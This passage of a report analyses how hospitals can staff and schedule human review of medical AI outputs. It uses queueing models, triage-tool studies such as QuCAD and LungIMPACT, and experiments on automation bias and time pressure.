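Pooled reviewers at a shared desk lack the treating clinician's knowledge of the patient. They also can't all do every check, since a pharmacist can check a dose but can't read a scan. Mixing one-line orders with long MRI reports in a single queue makes review times more uneven, which offsets some of the gain from pooling.

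Reviewers don't all need every skill, however. Green and colleagues cite work on call centres showing that, with limited cross-training, a centre that handles several kinds of call needs nearly as few staff as one where anyone can take any call. A hospital might have two desks and a few people qualified to work at either, who go wherever the queue is longer.

### Reviewers who also treat patients

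The calculations so far assume that reviewers spend the whole shift checking AI outputs. Many are doctors and nurses who do this between patients, and their availability is hard to predict. A manager can start by counting only the time they are free to review. If each reviewer is free for 75% of the shift, the manager needs 12 on duty to have 9 available on average.

Although 9 of the 12 reviewers would be available on average, there would sometimes be fewer. If they came and went independently, 6 or fewer would be available about 5% of the time, and at 60 outputs an hour the queue would grow whenever that happened. In practice their absences would be linked and would tend to coincide with extra work, because a multi-vehicle crash calls several doctors to the bedside at once and also produces scans and notes that need checking.

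Interruptions also lengthen checks, because a reviewer who returns to a half-read report has to find their place and may need to start again. If this adds an average of one minute per check at the example desk in normal hours, capacity falls from 50 outputs an hour to about 43, and utilisation rises from 80% to 93%. The average wait rises from 3.3 minutes to nearly 18. A sixth reviewer would cut it to about 2 minutes, but it would probably be cheaper to have someone else answer the phone.

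Green and colleagues do not resolve the problem of interruptions. In emergency departments, one physician often looks after several patients at once and switches between them, which ordinary queueing formulas do not describe. A hospital whose reviewers work this way should measure the time from opening an output to finishing it, including interruptions, and simulate the review desk. It could also make the ordinary formulas usable by setting fixed periods in which some reviewers only check outputs while others cover the patients.

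### How the permitted delay sets the cost

The time limit on a check can change the number of reviewers at the peak more than any refinement of the formula. For the example desk, with 60 outputs an hour for three hours:

| Requirement at the peak | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of checks start at once | 11 |
| At least 80% start at once | 9 |
| At least 95% start within 9 minutes | 8 |
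| Checks may wait until the recovery period | 5 |

The third requirement roughly corresponds to finishing a typical check within 15 minutes. In the last row, the desk accepts the backlog calculated earlier.

Live supervision needs far more people than reading transcripts afterwards, because the supervisor is busy for as long as the AI is talking to the patient. Suppose 60 patients an hour start a chat with an AI system and each chat lasts 20 minutes. Watching them all creates an offered load of 20, for which the square-root rule with β = 1 gives about 25 physicians. If the physicians instead read each transcript in 6 minutes, 9 would be enough.

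*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live supervision at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google's AMIE system took histories from 100 patients by text chat up to five days before their urgent care appointments, and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat over a video call with screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, and then spoke to the patient to correct any mistakes. The appointment was always with a different clinician, so each patient took up two clinicians' time.

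The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They commented in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Having no stops in 100 chats is reassuring but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource intensive and a possible gold standard for safety. Because the chats took place before booked appointments, a clinic could at least schedule them for its quiet hours, which it couldn't do for walk-in patients.

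Mo, a chatbot that a French health insurer added to its medical advice service, worked under a looser rule. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mo completed 298 conversations with patients in three weeks. A general practitioner had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a bad one and take over. After the chat, the practitioner had to review the whole conversation and check in with the patient. Of 1,265 messages, the practitioners rated 45 as poor and hid 3, none of which caused harm.

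Patients could read Mo's messages before anyone had checked them, so the rule only limited how long a bad message went uncorrected. Mo replied almost instantly and patients typically answered in about a minute, so a short conversation could end before the first deadline. Yet the practitioners still had to be available throughout and look at each conversation repeatedly. Mo sent only about four messages an hour on average, so the trial provides little evidence about a busy service. Lizée and colleagues list the effect on physicians' workload as a question for future research.

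Both systems gave patients medical information immediately, so a physician had to be close at hand. The guardrailed version of AMIE described earlier withholds individual advice until a physician approves it, so the check can happen later. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam of Google present live and deferred oversight as alternatives, with live oversight as a way to maximise safety. A hospital's choice between them depends partly on what the AI may tell patients on its own. If the AI only collects information, the hospital can choose when the check happens, provided the patient's condition can wait.

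Clinicians still need scheduled time for a deferred check. In the Boston study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 returned surveys that they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This was partly because staff had to transfer the transcripts by hand and email them. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to receive the material outside their usual preparation time, because they reviewed the same patient more than once. Delivering the summary when the clinician normally prepares for the visit would avoid the repeat review.

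Most desks receive both urgent and deferrable work. Suppose that half of the example desk's peak outputs can wait until the afternoon. The 30 urgent outputs an hour would then have an offered load of only 3. If the five reviewers put deferrable work aside whenever an urgent output arrived, they could start about three-quarters of the urgent checks immediately, and the average wait would be under a minute. The desk would still end the peak with a backlog of about 30 outputs, but nearly all of them could wait.

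## Deciding which outputs are checked first

The order in which reviewers check waiting outputs determines which patients wait longest. Many worklists are first come, first served. A priority queue instead sorts outputs into classes, and each free reviewer takes the oldest output from the highest class that isn't empty. In radiology, an AI flag often sets the class, but the flag can only shift waiting time from some patients to others.

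### How much a flag moves the waiting

Suppose one radiologist receives 8 scans an hour and takes an average of 6 minutes to read each, with reading times that vary as much as Erlang C assumes. Utilisation is 80%, and the average wait is 24 minutes. Now software flags 10% of the scans, and the radiologist reads those first, but always finishes the current scan.

Odoni's MIT lecture slides, *Queueing Systems* (2006), extend the reasoning behind the single-reviewer formula to each group. A flagged scan waits an average of 4.8 minutes for the scan in progress, plus the time needed to check the flagged scans already in the queue. That time is 0.08 times the flagged wait, because flagged scans take up 8% of the radiologist's time. The average flagged wait is therefore 4.8/(1 − 0.08) = 5.2 minutes. An unflagged scan waits for the scan in progress (4.8 minutes), the flagged scans already in the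 queue (0.4 minutes), the unflagged scans ahead of it (0.72 times its own wait) and any flagged scans that arrive while it waits (0.08 times its own wait). Its average wait is 5.2/(1 − 0.8) = 26.1 minutes.

Out of every 100 scans, 10 wait 18.8 minutes less each and 90 wait 2.1 minutes longer each, and both totals come to 188 minutes. They match because of Kleinrock's conservation law, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* sets out. Under this law, the sum of each class's average wait, weighted by the share of the reviewer's time that the class uses, is the same for every order of service, provided that reviewers never sit idle while work is waiting, finish each item they start, and spend the same time on an item whatever the order.

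A few scans gain a lot here and the rest lose little, but the exchange gets worse as the software flags more scans:

| Share of scans flagged | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0 minutes |
| 10% | 5.2 minutes | 26.1 minutes |
| 20% | 5.7 minutes | 28.6 minutes |
| 50% | 8.0 minutes | 40.0 minutes |
| 80% | 13.3 minutes | 66.7 minutes |

False alarms therefore cost time even if the radiologist dismisses them quickly, because they push back every scan behind them.

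Checking flagged scans first saves little time in a quiet department because waits are already short. At 4 scans an hour, the average wait is 4 minutes. If 10% of scans are flagged and checked first, they wait an average of 2.5 minutes, 1.5 minutes less, while the others wait 4.2 minutes. Nearly all of the 2.5 minutes is spent waiting for the radiologist to finish the current scan.

A radiologist could also interrupt an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives. At 8 scans an hour, that would cut the wait for flagged scans from 5.2 minutes to 0.5 and raise the wait for unflagged scans only to 26.6 minutes. This calculation optimistically assumes that the radiologist resumes the interrupted scan exactly where they left off, and the waiting times would not reflect any findings missed because of the interruption.

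When a desk checks several kinds of output, Odoni's rule keeps the total harm from waiting lowest under a steady load. The desk divides the harm from a minute's delay by the review time and checks the class with the highest result first. Suppose a minute's delay causes 1 point of harm for a dose order that takes 2 minutes to check, and 4 points for a scan report that takes 10. The order scores 0.5 and the report 0.4, so the order goes first, because checking it holds up the report by only 2 minutes. If delaying the report caused 6 points of harm a minute, the report would go first.

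If every delay is treated as equally harmful, the rule becomes shortest job first. This is a risky default in a hospital because complicated patients tend to need long reviews, which would always go to the back of the queue. Someone with clinical knowledge has to score how harmful each delay would be.

### The FDA's model and the Chicago scans

Researchers at the FDA have built a queueing model of this kind for AI triage tools and turned it into a simulation program called QuCAD. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, describe the theory. A tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, so the average wait for those patients is a mixture:

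average wait with the disease = sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait

In the case above, a tool with 90% sensitivity gives an average wait of 0.9 × 5.2 + 0.1 × 26.1 = 7.3 minutes, against 24 without it. QuCAD assumes that the radiologist interrupts the current read for each flagged scan. For one radiologist with 10-minute reads, Thompson and colleagues report that AI cuts the wait by about 2 minutes at 30% utilisation and about an hour at 80%. The hour looks too high, since the average wait without AI would be only 40 minutes at those settings and the reduction about 36. The reduction still grows steeply with the load, and it shrinks when a second radiologist is on duty.

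*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, by FDA and University of Chicago researchers, tested QuCAD against 11,252 CT scans for suspected lung clots. The hospital had installed an Aidoc tool that flags these clots, with a reported sensitivity of 90.6%. For clot-positive scans, the researchers compared the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report before and after the tool was installed.

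| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average turnaround before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| Average turnaround with AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Saving that QuCAD predicted | 29.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Average gap between arriving scans of all kinds | 2.17 minutes | 3.19 minutes |
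| Utilisation with three radiologists | about 95% | about 64% |

The last row, derived from the study's average reading time of about 6.2 minutes across all scans in the queue, explains the difference between the two columns. With the same inputs, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 36 minutes in working hours and a little over 2 minutes outside them, so there was almost no waiting time to save off-hours.

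QuCAD also predicts that the working-hours saving would fall almost to zero if the department added a fourth radiologist, which would cut utilisation to about 71% and the average wait to under 3 minutes. A fourth radiologist would shorten the wait for every patient, whereas the AI shortens it only for those it flags and makes the others wait longer. By the model's estimate, the tool could save nearly an hour in the off-hours, with one radiologist fewer and slightly slower arrivals.

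The model's match with the hospital is less impressive than the table suggests because it depends on the assumed number of radiologists. The researchers could not determine from timestamps how many were available, so they ran the model with two to five. They compared the hospital's results with the three-radiologist run, although the department usually had three or four. With four, the model predicted almost no saving in working hours, while the observed saving was 22 minutes.

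The study also has weaknesses. The researchers dropped 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because their recorded end times, which staff typed in by hand, were later than their reports. There was no control group, and the 29 months with AI included the first two years of the pandemic. Much of the gain came from shortening the longest delays. The median working-hours turnaround fell from 35.4 minutes to 22.4, while the time exceeded by the slowest 2.5% of scans fell from 425 minutes to 199. Off-hours, the median rose slightly.

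The earlier studies of clot triage listed in the Chicago paper had mixed results. Schmuelling and colleagues (2021) found a saving of 7 minutes that could easily be chance, and Rothenberg and colleagues (2023) saw turnaround fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, which could also be chance. Batra and colleagues (2023) found a significant saving of 12 minutes. Results differed most for incidental clots, which turn up on scans ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues (2023) saw the median turnaround for these fall from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148, while Savage and colleagues (2024) found no significant change.

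Differences in workload may explain this pattern, since the simple model predicts large savings where scans wait for days and none where they wait for minutes. Hospitals also differ in their tools, and small studies can miss real effects. Before buying a triage tool, a hospital should calculate its average wait at each time of day, because the tool cannot save more than that.

### Faster reports and later delays

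A faster report helps the patient only if somebody acts on it sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five English hospital trusts (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). AI read the X-rays throughout the trial, but it moved abnormal ones up the list only on randomly chosen days.

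On days with prioritisation, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London trust that ran it, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Patients still had to hear the result, get a CT appointment and see a specialist.

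Woznitza and colleagues advise against worklist prioritisation for these X-rays. Having radiographers report X-rays immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day might work instead. In an earlier, smaller study of this approach by members of the same team, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The result of Woznitza and colleagues' trial probably does not carry over to an emergency department, where the doctor who ordered the scan may be waiting for the report.

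Prioritisation looks more useful where a very long routine queue contains some urgent cases by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026) simulated this with 848 stomach biopsies from the NHS in Wales. Clinicians had sent 6 of the 40 cancers down the routine route, where the median turnaround at the slowest site was 26 working days. The AI flagged all 40 cancers and raised 23 false cancer alerts. With so few cancers, this result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

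### Several tools on one worklist

The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage tools, and most look for a single condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends QuCAD to departments that use several tools at once. The study simulated one radiologist reading brain scans for three emergencies: a blocked large artery, bleeding beneath the brain's outer lining (subdural), and bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain (subarachnoid). One tool looked for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none looked for subarachnoid bleeds.

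Patients with the first two conditions waited less, and the time they saved grew as the department got busier. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited much longer than they would have without AI, although the simulation ranked their condition as more urgent than a subdural bleed. The only ones who moved up the queue were those the subdural tool flagged by mistake.

The department can treat all flags as one class or rank them by urgency. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking saved more time for the most urgent condition and less for the next, and that it hardly changed the delay for subarachnoid bleeds. In the 8-scans-an-hour case, if two tools each flag 10% of scans, every flagged scan waits 5.7 minutes when the flags are one class. If the tools are ranked, scans flagged by the first wait 5.2 minutes and those flagged by the second wait 6.2. Unflagged scans wait 28.6 minutes either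 way, so which conditions have a tool matters more than how the department ranks the flags.

Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test the extended model, but its main warning follows from the conservation law. Hospitals already have a partial remedy because referring doctors can request urgent reads. In the QuCAD theory, emergency requests go ahead of all AI-flagged scans. Thompson and colleagues found that the AI saved patients with the disease it looks for about as much time when half of all scans were emergencies as when none were.

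### Patients whom the AI fails to flag

A false negative is a scan that shows the disease but gets no flag. As long as a radiologist still reads every unflagged scan, the ordering harms the missed patient only by delaying the read. In the single-radiologist case, that patient waits slightly longer, 26.1 minutes instead of 24.

Checking flagged outputs first can delay unflagged ones much more in an overload. If flagged outputs always go first, the whole backlog is unflagged. Suppose AI flags half of the example desk's outputs. At the end of the three-hour peak, 30 unflagged outputs are waiting. Flagged outputs then arrive at 20 an hour, so the five reviewers can check only 30 unflagged ones an hour. The last unflagged output of the peak therefore waits an hour, compared with 36 minutes under first come, first served.

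Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg university hospital. An AI looked for eight findings, and the list put the most urgent first. The results for a collapsed lung, the most urgent of the eight, were:

| Order of reading | Average turnaround | Longest turnaround |
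|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI priority, set for few false alarms | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI priority, set for few misses | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI priority, few false alarms, with a wait limit | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Priority from a perfect AI | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

The average wait more than halved, but the longest wait grew by nearly five hours because the AI missed some collapsed lungs and their X-rays moved down the list. Making the AI more cautious cut the share of collapsed lungs it missed from 18% to 5% but did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the additional false alarms put more X-rays ahead of each missed case. The longest wait is an unreliable statistic because it depends on one patient. Newer models should miss fewer cases, but any they do miss will still go to the back of the list.

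In LungIMPACT, the AI classified the X-ray as normal and the radiologist classified it as abnormal for 22 of the 558 patients with cancer. Their median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both classified it as abnormal. The difference could be due to chance, and reading order probably explains only a small part of it, since the later steps took weeks.

### Cai and Zychlinski's scheduling rule

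Reading the unflagged scans sooner would find the missed cases sooner. Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025), work out when that is worth doing. In their model, AI sorts scans into a queue of suspected positives and a queue of suspected negatives, and a team of radiologists divides its time between the two. Each queue contains some errors. The radiologists favour the queue with the higher index:

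index = (reviews per hour / rate at which patients leave) × cost of waiting + value of correcting an error × share of errors in the queue × errors corrected per hour

The first part resembles Odoni's rule, adjusted for patients who give up and leave, and averages over the correctly and wrongly sorted scans in the queue. The second part is the reward for finding the AI's mistakes.

Suppose 15% of patients have the disease, and the AI flags 90% of them and clears 90% of the others. Then 39% of the flagged scans are false alarms, and 2% of the unflagged scans are missed disease. In one of Cai and Zychlinski's examples with these figures, finding a missed disease is worth 100 points and correcting a false alarm is worth 10, so flagged scans are checked first. If finding a missed disease is worth 400 points instead, with everything else the same, unflagged scans are checked first. The order therefore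 depends on how many points the hospital assigns to finding a missed disease, and few hospitals would find it easy to justify choosing 100 over 400.

When the AI was mediocre, the rule did much better than a version that ignores the AI's errors. This difference disappeared as the AI's accuracy rose, so a hospital with a very accurate tool loses little by using the simpler rule.

The model also assumes that radiologists read more slowly when the AI is wrong, because they have to work out why they disagree and document it. Cai and Zychlinski call this the anchoring effect. A stronger effect lowers the net benefit, which can become negative when a wrong suggestion makes reading take 2.2 times as long. They conclude that a department may then do better without AI triage.

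The experiments do not quite establish this, because they compare the proposed rule with another scheduling rule and not with a department that has no AI, but the basic mechanism is easy to check. Suppose the single radiologist who receives 8 scans an hour takes 12 minutes instead of 6 whenever the AI is wrong, which happens with one scan in ten among both flagged and unflagged scans. The average read rises to 6.6 minutes, utilisation rises to 88%, and the average wait goes from 24 minutes to 52. Flagged scans wait about 7 minutes, 17 fewer than before, but unflagged scans wait about 57, more than twice as long as before. A hospital can find out whether it has this problem by comparing reading times for scans where the radiologist agreed with the AI and scans where they disagreed.

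The model behind the rule also assumes that radiologists catch every AI error, which real radiologists do not. Its index divides by the rate at which patients leave, so Odoni's ratio is more practical for a checking desk.

### Wait limits and ageing

Cai and Zychlinski add a limit on the average wait for patients who have the disease and another for those who do not. Nobody knows which patients have the disease while their scans are waiting, so Cai and Zychlinski calculate both averages from the AI's accuracy, using the same mixture as Thompson and colleagues. If the limits are too tight, no schedule can meet them with the staff available. Looser limits can still move radiologists away from the queue with the higher index and lower the total benefit.

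A limit on the average wait for patients with the disease gives weak protection to those the AI misses. If the AI has 90% sensitivity, and flagged scans wait 5 minutes while missed ones wait 100, patients with the disease wait 14.5 minutes on average, which meets a 15-minute limit.

Limiting how long each scan can wait is safer than ranking by urgency alone. In the Hamburg simulation, X-rays that reached the limit moved to the front of the list. This cut the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung from 1,178 minutes to 979 and added only 3 minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues say the limit solves the problem of missed cases, but that claim is too strong. The longest turnaround for a collapsed lung was still 89 minutes longer than under first come, first served, and for congestion, the second most urgent finding, it was 1,357 minutes compared with 916.

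The limit should also be longer than the longest wait in an ordinary peak, which is 60 minutes for the example desk. If that desk flagged half its outputs and set a limit of 30 minutes, every unflagged output that arrived from an hour into the peak until well into the recovery would reach the limit. These outputs would fill the front of the list, and new flagged outputs would have to wait behind them. When an output reached the longer limit, the desk would move it to the front and bring in another reviewer.

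Ageing is a more gradual remedy, in which each output gains priority as it waits and urgent classes gain it faster. Suppose flagged scans gain 4 points a minute and unflagged scans gain 1, and the radiologist always takes the scan with the most points. An unflagged scan that has waited 40 minutes then has as many points as a flagged one that has waited 10, so newly flagged scans can't keep overtaking it. For the radiologist with 8 scans an hour, Kleinrock's formula for this rule gives average waits of 10.2 minutes for flagged scans and 25.5 for unflagged ones, compared with 5.2 and 26.1 under strict priority.

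Flagged patients thus wait 5 minutes longer, and the average unflagged patient waits about half a minute less. The rule is justified only by the time it saves for the scans that would otherwise have waited longest. With 10 points a minute instead of 4, the flagged wait would be 7.2 minutes, and the hospital can choose the ratio to suit the condition. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also describes a version in which priority rises as a deadline approaches. This would suit a hospital with a different target for each class, such as NHS England's recommended 12 hours for reports on urgent patients and 24 for other inpatients.

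A nurse who sees a patient getting worse can sometimes identify a dangerous condition on a scan the AI didn't flag, which neither remedy can do. The ward therefore needs a quick way to move a scan to the front of the queue, whatever the AI's result.

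## Keeping checks thorough when the queue is long

Sorting the queue well gets urgent outputs to a reviewer sooner, but it doesn't make the review more thorough. Reviewers tend to check less carefully when many outputs are waiting. Some researchers treat this as a reasonable response to the queue, while others attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which can affect reviewers even when nothing is waiting. The cause matters to managers because extra staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't correct automation bias.

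### Skipping a check as a rational choice

Bartolucci and Vivo assume that an experienced reviewer can glance at a draft and estimate its risk of error from clues such as vague citations, a missing calculation or an unusual request. The reviewer does best to examine the draft only if

risk of error > cost of reviewer time / (review effectiveness × cost of an error)

The loss from each minute of review is the harm done by delaying the outputs behind it. Review effectiveness is κ in the error curve given earlier, and it measures the reviewer's skill at finding errors. The loss from an error includes harm to the patient, correction work and legal exposure.

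The rule is to keep reviewing a draft only while another minute saves more than it costs. Each minute removes roughly a share κ of the remaining error risk, so it saves κ × remaining risk × cost of an error. The threshold is the risk at which this saving equals the cost of the minute. The reviewer should pass drafts below the threshold unread and review riskier ones until their remaining risk falls to it. No output is therefore released with an error risk above the threshold.

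In Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical example, the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329 when risky drafts become more common and nothing else changes, including how fast drafts arrive. Reviewers examine more drafts, utilisation goes from 50% to 62%, the average wait more than doubles, and the cost of reviewer time triples. A draft with an even chance of containing an error gets about 46 minutes of review before the change and 13 minutes after. Hospital peaks could push the threshold up further, because they often bring more outputs and sicker patients at the same time.

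These numbers are invented, and the rule works only if reviewers can see the risk and weigh errors as heavily as the hospital does. A fluent summary that leaves out an allergy looks safe. A reviewer whose manager watches turnaround times will notice every delay but may never hear about an error that another department corrects weeks later, so that reviewer's threshold will probably be too high for the patients' good.

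### What one minute per check costs

Suppose that 2% of the example desk's outputs contain an error, and that a reviewer who spends r minutes on an output misses an error with probability e^(−0.3r). At the peak of 60 outputs an hour, the length of the check has these effects:

| Review time | Utilisation | Errors missed | Escaped errors per 60 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 120% | 17% | 0.20 |
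| 5 minutes | 100% | 22% | 0.27 |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 30% | 0.36 |
| No check | – | 100% | 1.20 |

Cutting checks from 6 minutes to 5 lets the desk keep up except during chance surges. About 0.8 errors escape per three-hour peak instead of 0.6, or one extra error every five peaks, but the desk avoids most of the 90 hours of waiting that six-minute checks would cause (300 outputs waiting an average of 18 minutes each). The shorter check is better only if an escaped error does less harm than roughly 430 hours of waiting spread over many patients. A hospital might accept that trade-off for routine discharge letters but not for chemotherapy doses. Unless someone sets the check length in advance, each reviewer has to choose it alone during the peak.

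Bartolucci and Vivo's rule gives a rough idea of when reviewers would start skipping checks. If a 6-minute check is right in quiet hours, a 5-minute check is right once the cost of reviewer time rises by 35%, and skipping the check is right once it rises sixfold. In their model, that cost would rise more than tenfold if utilisation went from 80% to 95% and reviewers kept to 6 minutes. Reviewers would instead shorten or skip some checks, which would bring the load and the cost back down. The rule therefore predicts that reviewers who are almost fully occupied will pass some outputs unread well before a backlog appears.

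### Automation bias when nobody is waiting

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), along with later trials. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

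| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment probably overstates the danger in practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with any tool in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

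Missing flags can mislead reviewers as well. In a later eye-tracking study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A busy reviewer can inspect a marked spot in seconds but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked one, so this kind of error is harder to catch.

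Training does not reliably keep wrong AI suggestions from misleading physicians. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the physicians might have done even worse without the course. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of the problem may be how people take advice in general.

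Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested a fictitious AI for ear infections. The AI misled medical students the most, but on balance it did not mislead doctors with eleven or more years of experience. A hospital that staffs its night peaks with junior doctors may therefore be adding the risk from inexperience to the risk from a heavy workload.

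In large randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, clinicians who used AI found more cancers and precancerous growths than those who did not, so none of this means that clinicians do worse with AI overall. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A flag gives the clinician one spot to check, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, checks of drafts and recommendations need more protection at peak demand than checks of flags.

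### Time pressure and reliance on AI

Time limits make clinicians less accurate even without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of clinical questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% with a time limit, or 56.5% after adjusting for question difficulty. A hurried reviewer therefore has a less reliable opinion of their own to compare with the AI's.

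Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off moved to the wrong side along with a mistaken AI. (Some DNA tests need at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable.)

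Under time pressure, these switches were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight. The study could easily have missed a change in frequency, since 7% of about 560 estimates is only 39 switches. Some experts would have changed their answers on a second look without any AI, so 7% probably overstates the AI's effect.

The same gap appears in an experiment outside medicine. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first decided alone whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. They changed their decision on 17.7% of the pairs shown for 2 seconds and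 14.8% of those shown for 10 seconds.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer cut the number of correct decisions by 44%, 45% and 31% in the 2-, 5- and 10-second conditions, respectively. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the apparent harm from time pressure could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues found no significant effects in an earlier version with an easier test.

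Both experiments suggest that people rely more on AI when they are short of time, but neither had enough AI errors to show whether people also accept more of those errors. Relying on a good system is often sensible. With AI help, participants who saw the faces for 2 seconds were right 77.6% of the time, almost as often as those who saw them for 10 seconds (79.8%). But participants' final accuracy was well below the AI's 92.3% in every condition, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

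### Lung clots on 117,063 scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one large US health system that began installing a tool in 2019 to flag suspected lung clots on CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags in the first year and only 12% by the second. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Patients' death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year hardly changed.

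The radiologists may have learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations, and add that fear of liability may have pushed radiologists to agree with the tool.

The rise in monthly volume is weaker evidence of a heavier workload than it seems. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work. The number of radiologists signing these scans also fell from 309 before the tool to 187 with it, so the hospitals may have just assigned the scans to fewer radiologists. The study also did not measure reading time directly. Its "diagnostic speed", which stayed stable, is the time from the order for the scan to the diagnosis. This averaged about 3.6 hours, and much of it was presumably waiting.

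The death rates can rule out only a large harm. The tool flagged 10.7% of scans, so the fall in rejected flags from 30% to 12% changed about 2 decisions in every 100 scans. Even if all the newly accepted flags were false alarms, the harm from unnecessary blood thinners would hardly show in a 30-day death rate of about 5%.

Follow-up scans weakly suggest that the radiologists were learning. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the tool both detected a clot in 31%, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. But a new clot can form within a month, and the percentages imply only about 26 such patients. Independent experts could settle the question by re-reading a random sample of flagged scans from each year. If radiologists accepted a growing share of the false flags, automation bias would be the better explanation.

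### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Very short reviews appear to have been part of the design at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which drew on internal documents and interviews with former officials, describes a system called PxDx that let company doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in one month.

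Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At 6 minutes each, it would take 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for the two months, so the doctors could not have closed the gap by being more vigilant.

Cigna disputes the account. It called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it uses PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on their claims broke federal benefits law.

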